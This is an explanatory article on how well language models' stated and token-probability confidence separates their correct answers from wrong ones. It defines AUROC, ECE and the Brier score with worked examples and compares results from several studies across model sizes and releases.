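# Do newer or more capable language models know better when they are wrong?

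## Confidence, correctness and how the link between them is measured

In research on language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude), an answer's confidence is a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers disagree about whether this number separates right answers from wrong ones better in more capable models, in newer ones, in both or in neither. Most of the directly relevant studies date from December 2025 or later, and many are preprints, some with a single author.

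The dispute matters in practice when a user has more answers than time to check them. Checking every answer takes away much of the benefit of using a model, so the user needs a way to choose which ones to check. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a system in which software acts on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a human reviewer. This works only if confidence is lower for wrong answers. If confidence is the same for wrong and correct answers, the user might as well pick the answers to check at random.

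### Where the confidence comes from

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes when the prompt asks for one, usually from 0 to 100. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 33 models multiple-choice questions and asked each for an option letter and a confidence in a fixed format, without prompting them to reason step by step. The prompt in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) also defined the number as the probability that the chosen diagnosis was correct, given only the information in the case. This definition helps because an "80" could otherwise be a probability or just a conventional way of sounding fairly sure.

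These studies asked models to give their confidence together with their answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked models to estimate their probability of success before they attempted a programming task. An advance estimate is more useful when a failed attempt would have serious consequences, but the model has to make it without an answer to inspect.

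Token-probability confidence comes from the arithmetic that produces the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *L* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x)=\frac{e^{L(y;\,x)}}{\sum_{z} e^{L(z;\,x)}}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is one candidate for the next token, and *z* runs over the whole vocabulary. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, applied this to multiple-choice questions. They searched the model's response for the letter of its answer and recorded that letter's probability. If the model answered "B" and the letter had a probability of 0.72, the confidence was 72%.

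An open-ended answer has no single letter whose probability can serve as the model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead had the model propose an answer, asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. Another option is to average the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Both methods need token probabilities, which, as Alves and Vermeersch point out, a commercial model may not return to its users. Users can still ask such a model to state its confidence.

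Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the confidence a model states "explicit" and the confidence measured from its token probabilities "implicit". One can be good and the other poor in the same model, so a finding about stated confidence does not necessarily hold for token probabilities.

### Discrimination and AUROC

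Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Psychologists, who measured it in people first, call it metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve": the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Some papers write AUROC2 or Type-2 AUROC for the same quantity. With *c* for the confidences of the correct answers, *w* for those of the wrong answers, and *n* for the number of each,

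$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_c\,n_w}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>w_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=w_j]\right)$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers, with confidences of 70 and 50. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 60 and 70. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

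The name comes from a second way to calculate the same figure. As a threshold moves down from the top of the scale, a curve plots the share of correct answers above the threshold (vertical axis) against the share of wrong answers above it (horizontal axis). In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 before the threshold reaches the first wrong answer, at 70. It then moves halfway across, rises to 1 at the correct answer at 60, and moves the rest of the way across at the wrong answer at 50. The area under the curve is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1, again 5/6.

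An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. A model that writes 95 after every answer also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

The one pair in the wrong order makes extra work for a user with limited time. If the user checks everything below 65, they check the answers at 60 and 50, which catches one error but misses the one at 70. Raising the threshold to 75 catches both errors but requires a third check, because one of the three answers is correct. With a perfect ranking, two checks would have been enough to catch both errors.

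Subtracting 30 from every confidence leaves the correct answers at 60, 50 and 30 and the wrong ones at 40 and 20. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, and a user who also lowers the threshold by 30 checks the same answers as before. But the subtraction matters if the confidences are read as probabilities. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly, and its average confidence falls from 70%, which is ten points too high, to 40%, which is twenty points too low.

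### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, the probability of being correct given a confidence of *p* is *p*.

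With a finite number of answers nobody can test this at every value, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those groups, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th of *M* groups, acc is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and conf is the group's average confidence. The five answers above can be split into two groups, one with confidences of 50% and 60% and the other with 70%, 80% and 90%. The lower group has an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.05. The upper group has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.13. Weighting each gap by its group's share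 of the answers, two fifths and three fifths, gives an ECE of 0.10. After the subtraction, the ECE for the same groups is 0.20.

ECE depends on how predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences between ECEs from different papers therefore mean little.

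The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-z_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy. The five answers score 0.19 before the subtraction and 0.22 after it. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is a convenient summary, but changes in it are hard to interpret.

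A model's calibration and discrimination can differ completely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model has an ECE of zero but no discrimination if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe the reverse in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, where a model gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. It ranks the answers perfectly but is grossly overconfident about its errors. The cases compare as follows on the five answers.

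| Confidence on the three correct answers | Confidence on the two wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 60 | 70, 50 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 60, 50, 30 | 40, 20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 99, 99 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The model in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, but it would be the most useful to a user who knew to check every answer with a confidence below 100.

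Someone with a sample of graded answers can meet that proviso by working out how a model's confidence corresponds to its accuracy and converting the numbers, for example by reading 90 as 70 if answers at 90 are right 70% of the time. Alves and Vermeersch stress that such a conversion cannot fix weak discrimination, because if it preserves the order of the answers, it also preserves every mistake in that order. Discrimination is therefore the main concern for judging which model knows better when it is wrong. Calibration still matters to a user who sees a single answer and its confidence score, with no graded sample to interpret the score by.

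### Capability and release date

Two properties of a model might predict its discrimination. The first is capability, meaning general task performance. Plaut and colleagues measured it as average accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Barkan and colleagues built a composite score from four benchmarks covering programming, science and a range of academic and professional subjects. A model's size tier within its family is a rougher measure of capability. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and, usually, a training approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, comes in nano, mini and full versions.

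The other candidate is release date, when the developer made the model available. A generation is one step in a developer's sequence of releases, such as from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. Release date is a proxy for whatever the developer changed between releases, such as the training data, the training methods, or the behaviour that training rewarded. For example, the developer may have deliberately trained the newer model to give low confidence, or no answer, where an error is likely.

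The effects of a model's release date and its capability are hard to separate because newer models are usually more capable. Barkan and colleagues write of "newer and larger" models as a single group, and in most line-ups nearly all the newer models are also the larger ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, with its GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026. The later model is also more capable, so a difference in the quality of their confidence could come from either its release date or its capability. Comparing a longer series of flagship models does not help if each newer model is also more capable.

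Large and small models from the same release differ in capability but not in date, so comparing them can separate the effects of the two. The four models that Kadavath and colleagues studied suit this comparison unusually well because they share an architecture and training setup but range from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The three versions of GPT-5.4 offer a similar contrast among recent commercial models, though outsiders cannot confirm that the smaller versions were trained the same way as the full one.

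The complementary comparison is between small new models and large old ones, which differ in date but are roughly equal in capability. In tests by Plaut and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 58.6% of questions correctly, and the older Llama 2 with 70 billion answered 58.3%. Equal accuracy also makes their AUROC scores easier to compare, since AUROC depends partly on how accurate a model is. The match is imperfect because two models with the same average can be strong on different questions. The older model is also almost nine times the size of the newer one, so any effect of size itself would work against the newer model.

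If discrimination depends on capability, the large model of a release should discriminate better between its correct and incorrect answers than the small one, and old and new models of equal accuracy should discriminate about equally well. If it depends instead on other changes between generations, old and new models of equal accuracy should differ, while the large and small models of a release should discriminate about equally well. Both differences could also appear, or neither could appear consistently.

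Researchers have drawn three different conclusions. Some conclude that discrimination improves with capability, so a model that answers more questions correctly also has more informative confidence. Others conclude that it improves with newer releases, because some changes in training between generations lower a model's confidence on the errors it still makes. A third group concludes that neither capability nor release date reliably predicts discrimination, so anyone who intends to rely on a model's confidence has to measure it directly.

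## The view that more capable models discriminate better

A model with no relevant knowledge of a set of four-option questions still answers about a quarter of them correctly by luck. Its confidence cannot separate the lucky answers from the wrong ones, so its AUROC stays near 0.5. Once a model has learned part of the material, some questions touch on learned facts that strongly favour one option. The model is usually right on these questions, and its chosen letter has a high probability. On other questions it has less to go on, so the probability spreads over several letters and errors are more common. Supporters of the view that more capable models discriminate better extend this reasoning to all models. They argue that a model with better evidence for its answers also has better evidence about which answers are weak.

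The argument makes better discrimination likely but doesn't guarantee it. A popular misconception, for example, can give a model strong evidence for a wrong answer, which the model then gives with high confidence. If a more capable model avoids the errors a weaker model was unsure about but repeats the confident ones, its accuracy is higher but its discrimination is lower. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is larger.

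Plaut and colleagues supplied the early evidence in 2024. They tested 14 chat models (models trained further to respond to users) on five multiple-choice datasets covering school science, everyday situations, academic and professional subjects, common misconceptions and ambiguous pronouns. The prompts asked for only the letter of the answer, and the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to that letter. They calculated an AUROC for each model on each dataset under two wordings of the prompt, then averaged each model's ten results.

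Models with higher accuracy also tended to have higher AUROC. The weakest model, Falcon 7B, answered 29.1% of questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.52, while the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 86.6% and 0.86. Across all 14 models the correlation was 0.83, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. If accuracy and AUROC were unrelated, a correlation that strong would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The correlation was higher, at 0.91, when AUROC was calculated from the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities, for the 12 models for which they were available.

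The results for the weakest models fit the argument from luck. Among the ten most accurate models, AUROC was clearly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording, compared with 20 of 40 among the other four.

WinoGrande, the dataset of ambiguous pronouns, comes closest to a test with misleading questions. The models were about as accurate on it as on the dataset of everyday situations, but their average AUROC was 0.58 instead of 0.68. Plaut and colleagues suspect that this is because the dataset was designed to trick models. Confidence was least informative on this dataset, but GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model, still had the highest AUROC, at 0.78.

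Calibration, by contrast, correlated so weakly with accuracy that the correlation could have been due to chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore predicted that, if developers kept fine-tuning models the same way, discrimination would improve as models became more capable but calibration would not.

### Model size

The idea that larger models are better at knowing when they are wrong predates that prediction. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the larger models in their series were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that this work covered a single series, mostly of models without chat training, and did not test whether the probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones.

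In the 2024 tests, a model's size predicted its AUROC less well than its accuracy did. Among the 12 models of known size, the correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC was 0.58, which was of borderline statistical significance. Plaut and colleagues infer that extra parameters may help only by making a model more capable. The two Llama models of equal accuracy support this interpretation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.69 and the much smaller Llama 3 had one of 0.71.

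Later studies mostly agree that size helps, up to a point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score in every family tested, though that score mixes discrimination with calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured AUROC itself in 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models answered about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to one of the datasets Plaut and colleagues used.

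Tao and colleagues used one prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and wording that reflected any doubt. They took up to three measures of confidence from each response: the stated number, the average token probability of the whole response, and a rating of how certain the wording sounded, in which "probably" counted as less confident than a flat assertion. A separate model gave that rating without seeing the stated number.

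To isolate the effect of size, they compared models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that had similar training. These are the results without the family's reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers:

| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
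| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The smallest model's stated confidence is close to useless, and the 4-billion-parameter model's is much better. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rises by another 17 points, but AUROC stays at about 0.7. In reasoning mode, the 4-billion model has a higher AUROC than the 32-billion one (0.78 against 0.73). Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more reliable but that the gains level off.

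In the wording column, however, the small models discriminate better. Tao and colleagues attribute this to responses that ignored the instructions. The separate model tended to rate these responses as uncertain, and many were also wrong, so ignoring the instructions made discrimination look better than it was. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the capability view.

### Accuracy beyond the original 14 models

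Tao and colleagues also compared models by accuracy and concluded that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence. Their main example is Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, which was among the best on all three measures. The text of the paper gives its accuracy as 67%, about 15 points below that of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, but the full results list it at 88.0%, above all three models. The researchers discarded an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, so the two figures could both be right if one counts unusable responses as errors and the other excludes them. At 88.0%, the example mostly supports the capability view, because Qwen3-235B is then more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 and has a higher AUROC than either on every measure available for them. Grok-3 is an exception because it is less accurate than Qwen3-235B but has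 a slightly higher AUROC for both stated confidence (0.79 against 0.78) and wording (0.77 against 0.76).

Other pairs in the same results show more clearly that models with similar accuracy can differ in discrimination. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B answered 60.1% and 61.0% of questions correctly, but the AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.74 and 0.64. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 (76.6% against 79.1%), but its token probabilities discriminated far better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.68. This second gap needs some caution because the token probabilities were averaged over the whole response, so they also reflect how predictable the wording of the explanation is. Plaut and colleagues used only the probability of the answer letter.

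More accurate models still tended to discriminate better. Excluding base models and compressed duplicates, models with an accuracy below 50% had an average AUROC of about 0.55 for stated confidence, compared with about 0.68 for those between 50% and 70% and about 0.74 for those above 70%. Scores in the top group ranged widely, from 0.58 to 0.79. The lowest was for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which had an accuracy of 91.5%.

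Accuracy and AUROC agree more closely in a recent medical comparison. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam-style questions. A decision model receives a question with a fixed list of options and returns its choice and a probability for each option, without writing a text response. The study used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence.

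| Decision model | Accuracy | AUROC | 95% interval for AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 0.895 | 0.869–0.918 |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 0.892 | 0.868–0.914 |
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 0.880–0.920 |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 0.901 | 0.879–0.922 |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 | 0.839–0.889 |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 | 0.837–0.890 |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 0.782–0.840 |
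| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 79.6% | 0.825 | 0.799–0.850 |
| Clef Omni | 79.4% | 0.806 | 0.776–0.835 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 0.766 | 0.734–0.795 |
| Drex v1.5 | 73.5% | 0.777 | 0.749–0.803 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 0.765–0.816 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 0.759–0.808 |

The models rank almost the same by accuracy as by AUROC, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The four most accurate models have the four highest AUROCs, and the four least accurate have the four lowest. Within each group, the two orders differ. Kev 4B, for example, is six points less accurate than Clef Flash but has a slightly higher AUROC, though the intervals overlap too much to rank the two.

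The difference between the top and the bottom of the table matters to a user who wants to review only the doubtful answers. If the user accepts every answer with a probability of at least 0.90, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong with either Kev 4B or Decider V1.1. But the user would accept 963 of Decider's answers and review 310, compared with accepting 199 of Kev's and reviewing 1,074.

The comparison omits the study's most capable models, where evidence would matter most for the capability view. Freyer and colleagues also tested 15 configurations of ordinary text-generating models, the best of which answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, but did not collect confidences from them. The comparison of accuracy with AUROC therefore covers only models with accuracies up to 89%. The questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training, and Freyer and colleagues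 did not measure how often this happened.

### Models of similar accuracy

These results count against the simple claim that the more capable of two models discriminates better. A correlation across the whole range of ability is a poor guide when comparing two models of similar ability, and users often have to choose between such models. Even in the data behind the original prediction, they can differ widely in how well they discriminate. In the tests by Plaut and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B both answered about 67% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.60.

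Plaut and colleagues also measured how such a gap affects scores when models can abstain. They awarded one point for a correct answer, subtracted two for a wrong one and gave nothing for an abstention. When GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR had to answer every question, both scored just under 2 points per 100 questions. Plaut and colleagues then used 20 graded questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model's answer counted as an abstention. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose to 27.0, while SOLAR's rose only to 9.4.

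Supporters of the capability view can reply that it describes a tendency, and that models from different developers differ in much besides capability. The 2024 prediction assumed that fine-tuning practice would stay the same, so a fairer test compares models with similar training. In each of the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, the larger model was more accurate and had the higher AUROC, although Yi's AUROC rose by less than 0.01 despite a 17-point rise in accuracy. The two Mistral models were an exception, since Mixtral was 12 points more accurate than the smaller Mistral 7B but discriminated slightly worse.

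The reply is weaker for later and stronger models. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each had a lower AUROC than their mini versions, for both stated confidence and token probability. Nazzal found a similar reversal between the two smaller GPT-4.1 models. On diagnostic cases, the nano version scored 0.87 and the larger mini version 0.79, though 108 answers per model are too few to settle which model discriminates better.

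The medical comparison is the better recent evidence for the capability view, because all 13 models answered the same questions and gave their probabilities in the same form. Models that were ten or twenty points more accurate than others had a clear advantage, though some of it may arise because AUROC itself depends on accuracy. For models within a few points of each other, the comparison gives no reason to expect the more accurate one to have more informative confidence.

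## The view that newer releases discriminate better

If two models of equal accuracy can differ in discrimination, something besides accuracy must affect discrimination. Those who expect newer releases to discriminate better point to changes in training, which can alter a model's confidence without changing its answers. For example, a developer could penalise confident wrong answers more heavily than those given with low confidence. The model would then do better in training by giving low confidence on the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

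This argument doesn't guarantee progress, because a change in training can also make confidence less informative. In a 2017 study of image classifiers (programs that label pictures), Guo and colleagues found that newer networks had worse calibration than older ones. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that calibration had improved in the latest ones.

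### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

The broadest evidence on language model releases comes from the Atlas, a single-author preprint by Cacioli, an independent researcher. Its second version includes revisions made during peer review. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models from six developers the same 1,500 questions from MMLU, with 250 in each of six subject groups. MMLU is a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

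The models answered each question in a new conversation and rated their confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). Some runs stopped early because the testing platform timed out, and Cacioli excluded responses without a usable answer or confidence rating, which left 46,157 responses.

Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 95.1%, and AUROC from 0.498 for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. To test whether the differences in AUROC depended on the choice of questions, Cacioli split the questions into random halves and calculated each model's AUROC on both. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, so a model that discriminated well on one half usually did so on the other.

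Discrimination also varied by subject. The average AUROC was 0.750 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, compared with 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning, which includes mathematics. But a single model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses on one half of the questions mostly did not reappear on the other half. Comparing releases by their AUROC over all questions is therefore safer.

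### AUROC from one release to the next

The Atlas includes several models from the same product line, so it can show how AUROC changed from one release to the next. The accuracies below are calculated from its error counts.

| Models, oldest to newest | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 94.3%, 94.7%, 95.1%, 94.7% | 0.708, 0.798, 0.806, 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 93.6%, 94.6%, 93.5% | 0.773, 0.795, 0.777 |
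| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 86.6%, 90.7%, 95.1% | 0.623, 0.728, 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82.0%, 90.2% | 0.639, 0.655 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 93.7%, 94.9% | 0.712, 0.765 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 78.6%, 93.9% | 0.565, 0.771 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 | 91.5%, 87.2%, 90.2% | 0.769, 0.716, 0.734 |

The newest model has a higher AUROC than the oldest in every line except DeepSeek's, but the gains are uneven. Opus improved by 0.09 between versions 4.1 and 4.5, then stayed at about 0.8. Those two versions came out less than four months apart, according to the dates in Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Gemini Flash improved by 0.105 in one step and by only 0.003 in the next, even though accuracy rose by more than four points both times. Sonnet hardly changed.

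The largest gain, 0.206, was between the two Gemma models, which were also released the furthest apart of the pairs with known dates. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) announced the older one in March 2025, and The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reported the launch of the newer one in April 2026.

Cacioli's chart shows steady progress for DeepSeek too, but only because it orders the models as V3.1, V3.2 and R1, when the version of R1 in the Atlas is the oldest of the three. That version was released on 28 May 2025, V3.1 on 21 August and V3.2 on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2025). In order of release, AUROC fell from 0.769 to 0.716 and then partly recovered to 0.734. Accuracy followed the same pattern, so DeepSeek's results fit the capability view better.

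### Monitoring gain and error removal

A newer model can have a higher AUROC without being better at flagging its errors. Suppose an older model gives three correct answers, with confidences of 90, 85 and 80, and two wrong answers, with confidences of 95 and 60. The error at 95 ranks above all the correct answers and the error at 60 ranks below them, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A newer model could raise this to 1 by making the same two errors but with confidence of 65 instead of 95 on one of them, which is a monitoring gain. It could also reach 1 by answering that question correctly with every confidence unchanged, which is error removal. Both improve the model, but after error removal it may still be highly confident on a question it can't answer.

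To distinguish error removal from a monitoring gain, Cacioli compared pairs of models question by question. He took the questions that the older model answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, counted how many the newer model answered correctly, and calculated the average change in confidence on those it still got wrong. A large share of corrected answers with little change in confidence on the rest indicates error removal, while a clear fall in confidence on the remaining errors indicates a monitoring gain.

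| Older and newer model | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model fixed | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 points |

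Opus 4.1 made 86 errors, 80 of them with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 answered 28 of those 80 questions correctly. On the 52 it still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2, a drop far too consistent across questions to be plausibly due to chance. Cacioli classifies the change from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 as a monitoring gain. Confidence did not fall further between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which fits the flat AUROC after version 4.5.

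Gemma 3 27B gave nearly all of its errors a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B corrected 265 of these 321 errors. Its confidence on the other 56 was lower than Gemma 3's, but the difference could be due to chance. Cacioli classifies the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as mainly error removal.

The same pattern appears in the questions that only the newer model got wrong. Gemma 4's average confidence was 90.8 on its 32 such errors, while Opus 4.7's was 71.5 on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 got right. A user who reviews every answer with confidence below 80 would therefore probably catch more of these new errors from Opus 4.7 than from Gemma 4.

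Cacioli also applied the test to the step from DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 and classified it as error removal. R1 is the older model, so that result does not measure progress between releases. The step from V3.1 to V3.2 goes from an older model to a newer one, and Cacioli calls it a weak monitoring gain.

The Opus result may be partly an effect of selecting answers with high confidence. High confidence scores are partly due to chance, so a second model would tend to give lower ones even if nothing had improved. This effect is probably small because the threshold excluded only 6 of Opus 4.1's 86 errors. The comparison of Opus 4.5 with 4.7 used the same threshold and found no fall in confidence.

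More seriously, the test measures confidence on errors without comparing it to confidence on correct answers. A model that subtracted eight points from every confidence would appear to monitor its errors better, but its AUROC would not change. Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence on the 28 questions it fixed from 85.7 to 77.9, almost exactly as much as on the 52 it still got wrong. After the change, its average confidence was higher on the 52 wrong answers (81.2) than on the 28 correct ones (77.9).

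The improvement in AUROC must therefore come mostly from better separation between these difficult questions and the roughly 1,400 that both models answered correctly. Opus 4.5 became better at giving low confidence to difficult questions, but not at distinguishing its wrong answers to those questions from its correct ones. This still helps a user decide what to check, but some of the extra checks will be of correct answers.

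Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern. Its confidence rose on the questions it newly got right and fell slightly on those it still got wrong, so within this group its confidence separated right from wrong better than before. "Mainly error removal" fairly describes why Gemma 4 makes fewer confident errors, but it doesn't rule out that the model's confidence is also more informative than Gemma 3's.

### Old and new models of similar accuracy

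Opus 4.5's AUROC is 0.09 higher than Opus 4.1's, which is the best evidence in the Atlas for the view that newer releases discriminate better. The two models differ by only seven errors in 1,500 questions, so higher accuracy on these questions can hardly explain the gain. Both models answer nearly all the MMLU questions correctly, so Opus 4.5 may be more capable in ways that MMLU no longer measures. Even so, accuracy alone would not have shown that its confidence had become more informative.

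This looks less like progress when compared with the other Claude models. Sonnet 4 came out before Opus 4.1 and made slightly more errors, yet it already had an AUROC of 0.773. Apart from Opus 4.1, all eight Claude models in the Atlas score between 0.767 and 0.806, including the small Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done little more than return the Opus line to the Claude family's usual level.

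Haiku 4.5, a small new model, is less accurate than Opus 4.1, a large older one (91.6% against 94.3%), but has the higher AUROC (0.767 against 0.708), as the release view predicts. This result, too, depends on the low AUROC of Opus 4.1.

Model pairs from other developers give mixed results. Each row below compares an older and a newer model from the same developer, with accuracies within 1.5 points of each other.

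| Older model | Newer model | Accuracy, older and newer | AUROC, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3%, 94.7% | 0.708, 0.798 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7%, 94.9% | 0.712, 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6%, 93.5% | 0.773, 0.777 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.5%, 90.2% | 0.769, 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.7%, 90.2% | 0.728, 0.655 |
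| GPT-oss-120B | GPT-5.4 | 89.6%, 89.5% | 0.800, 0.649 |

The newer model is clearly ahead in two of these pairs, about level in one and behind in three, but some of the gaps are small. When Cacioli retested Zhipu's GLM-5 on the same 598 questions three months later, its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. The two runs produced 35 and 38 errors. Most models in the table made more, so their scores should be steadier, but a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 between two releases is still weak evidence of a real change.

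The gap between OpenAI's models is much larger, and it favours the older ones. OpenAI announced the two open-weight GPT-oss models on 5 August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing gpt-oss*). GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*), and its mini and nano versions on 17 March (Willison, 2026, in a second post). The older models had AUROCs of 0.793 (20 billion parameters) and 0.800 (120 billion). All three newer models scored lower, at 0.649 for GPT-5.4, 0.651 for mini and 0.582 for nano.

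GPT-oss-120B's score of 0.800 is based on only 518 questions, because the model gave no readable confidence on most of the others. Those 518 are not a random sample, so the score could be too high or too low. But GPT-oss-20B answered all 1,500 questions and scored 0.14 higher than any version of GPT-5.4.

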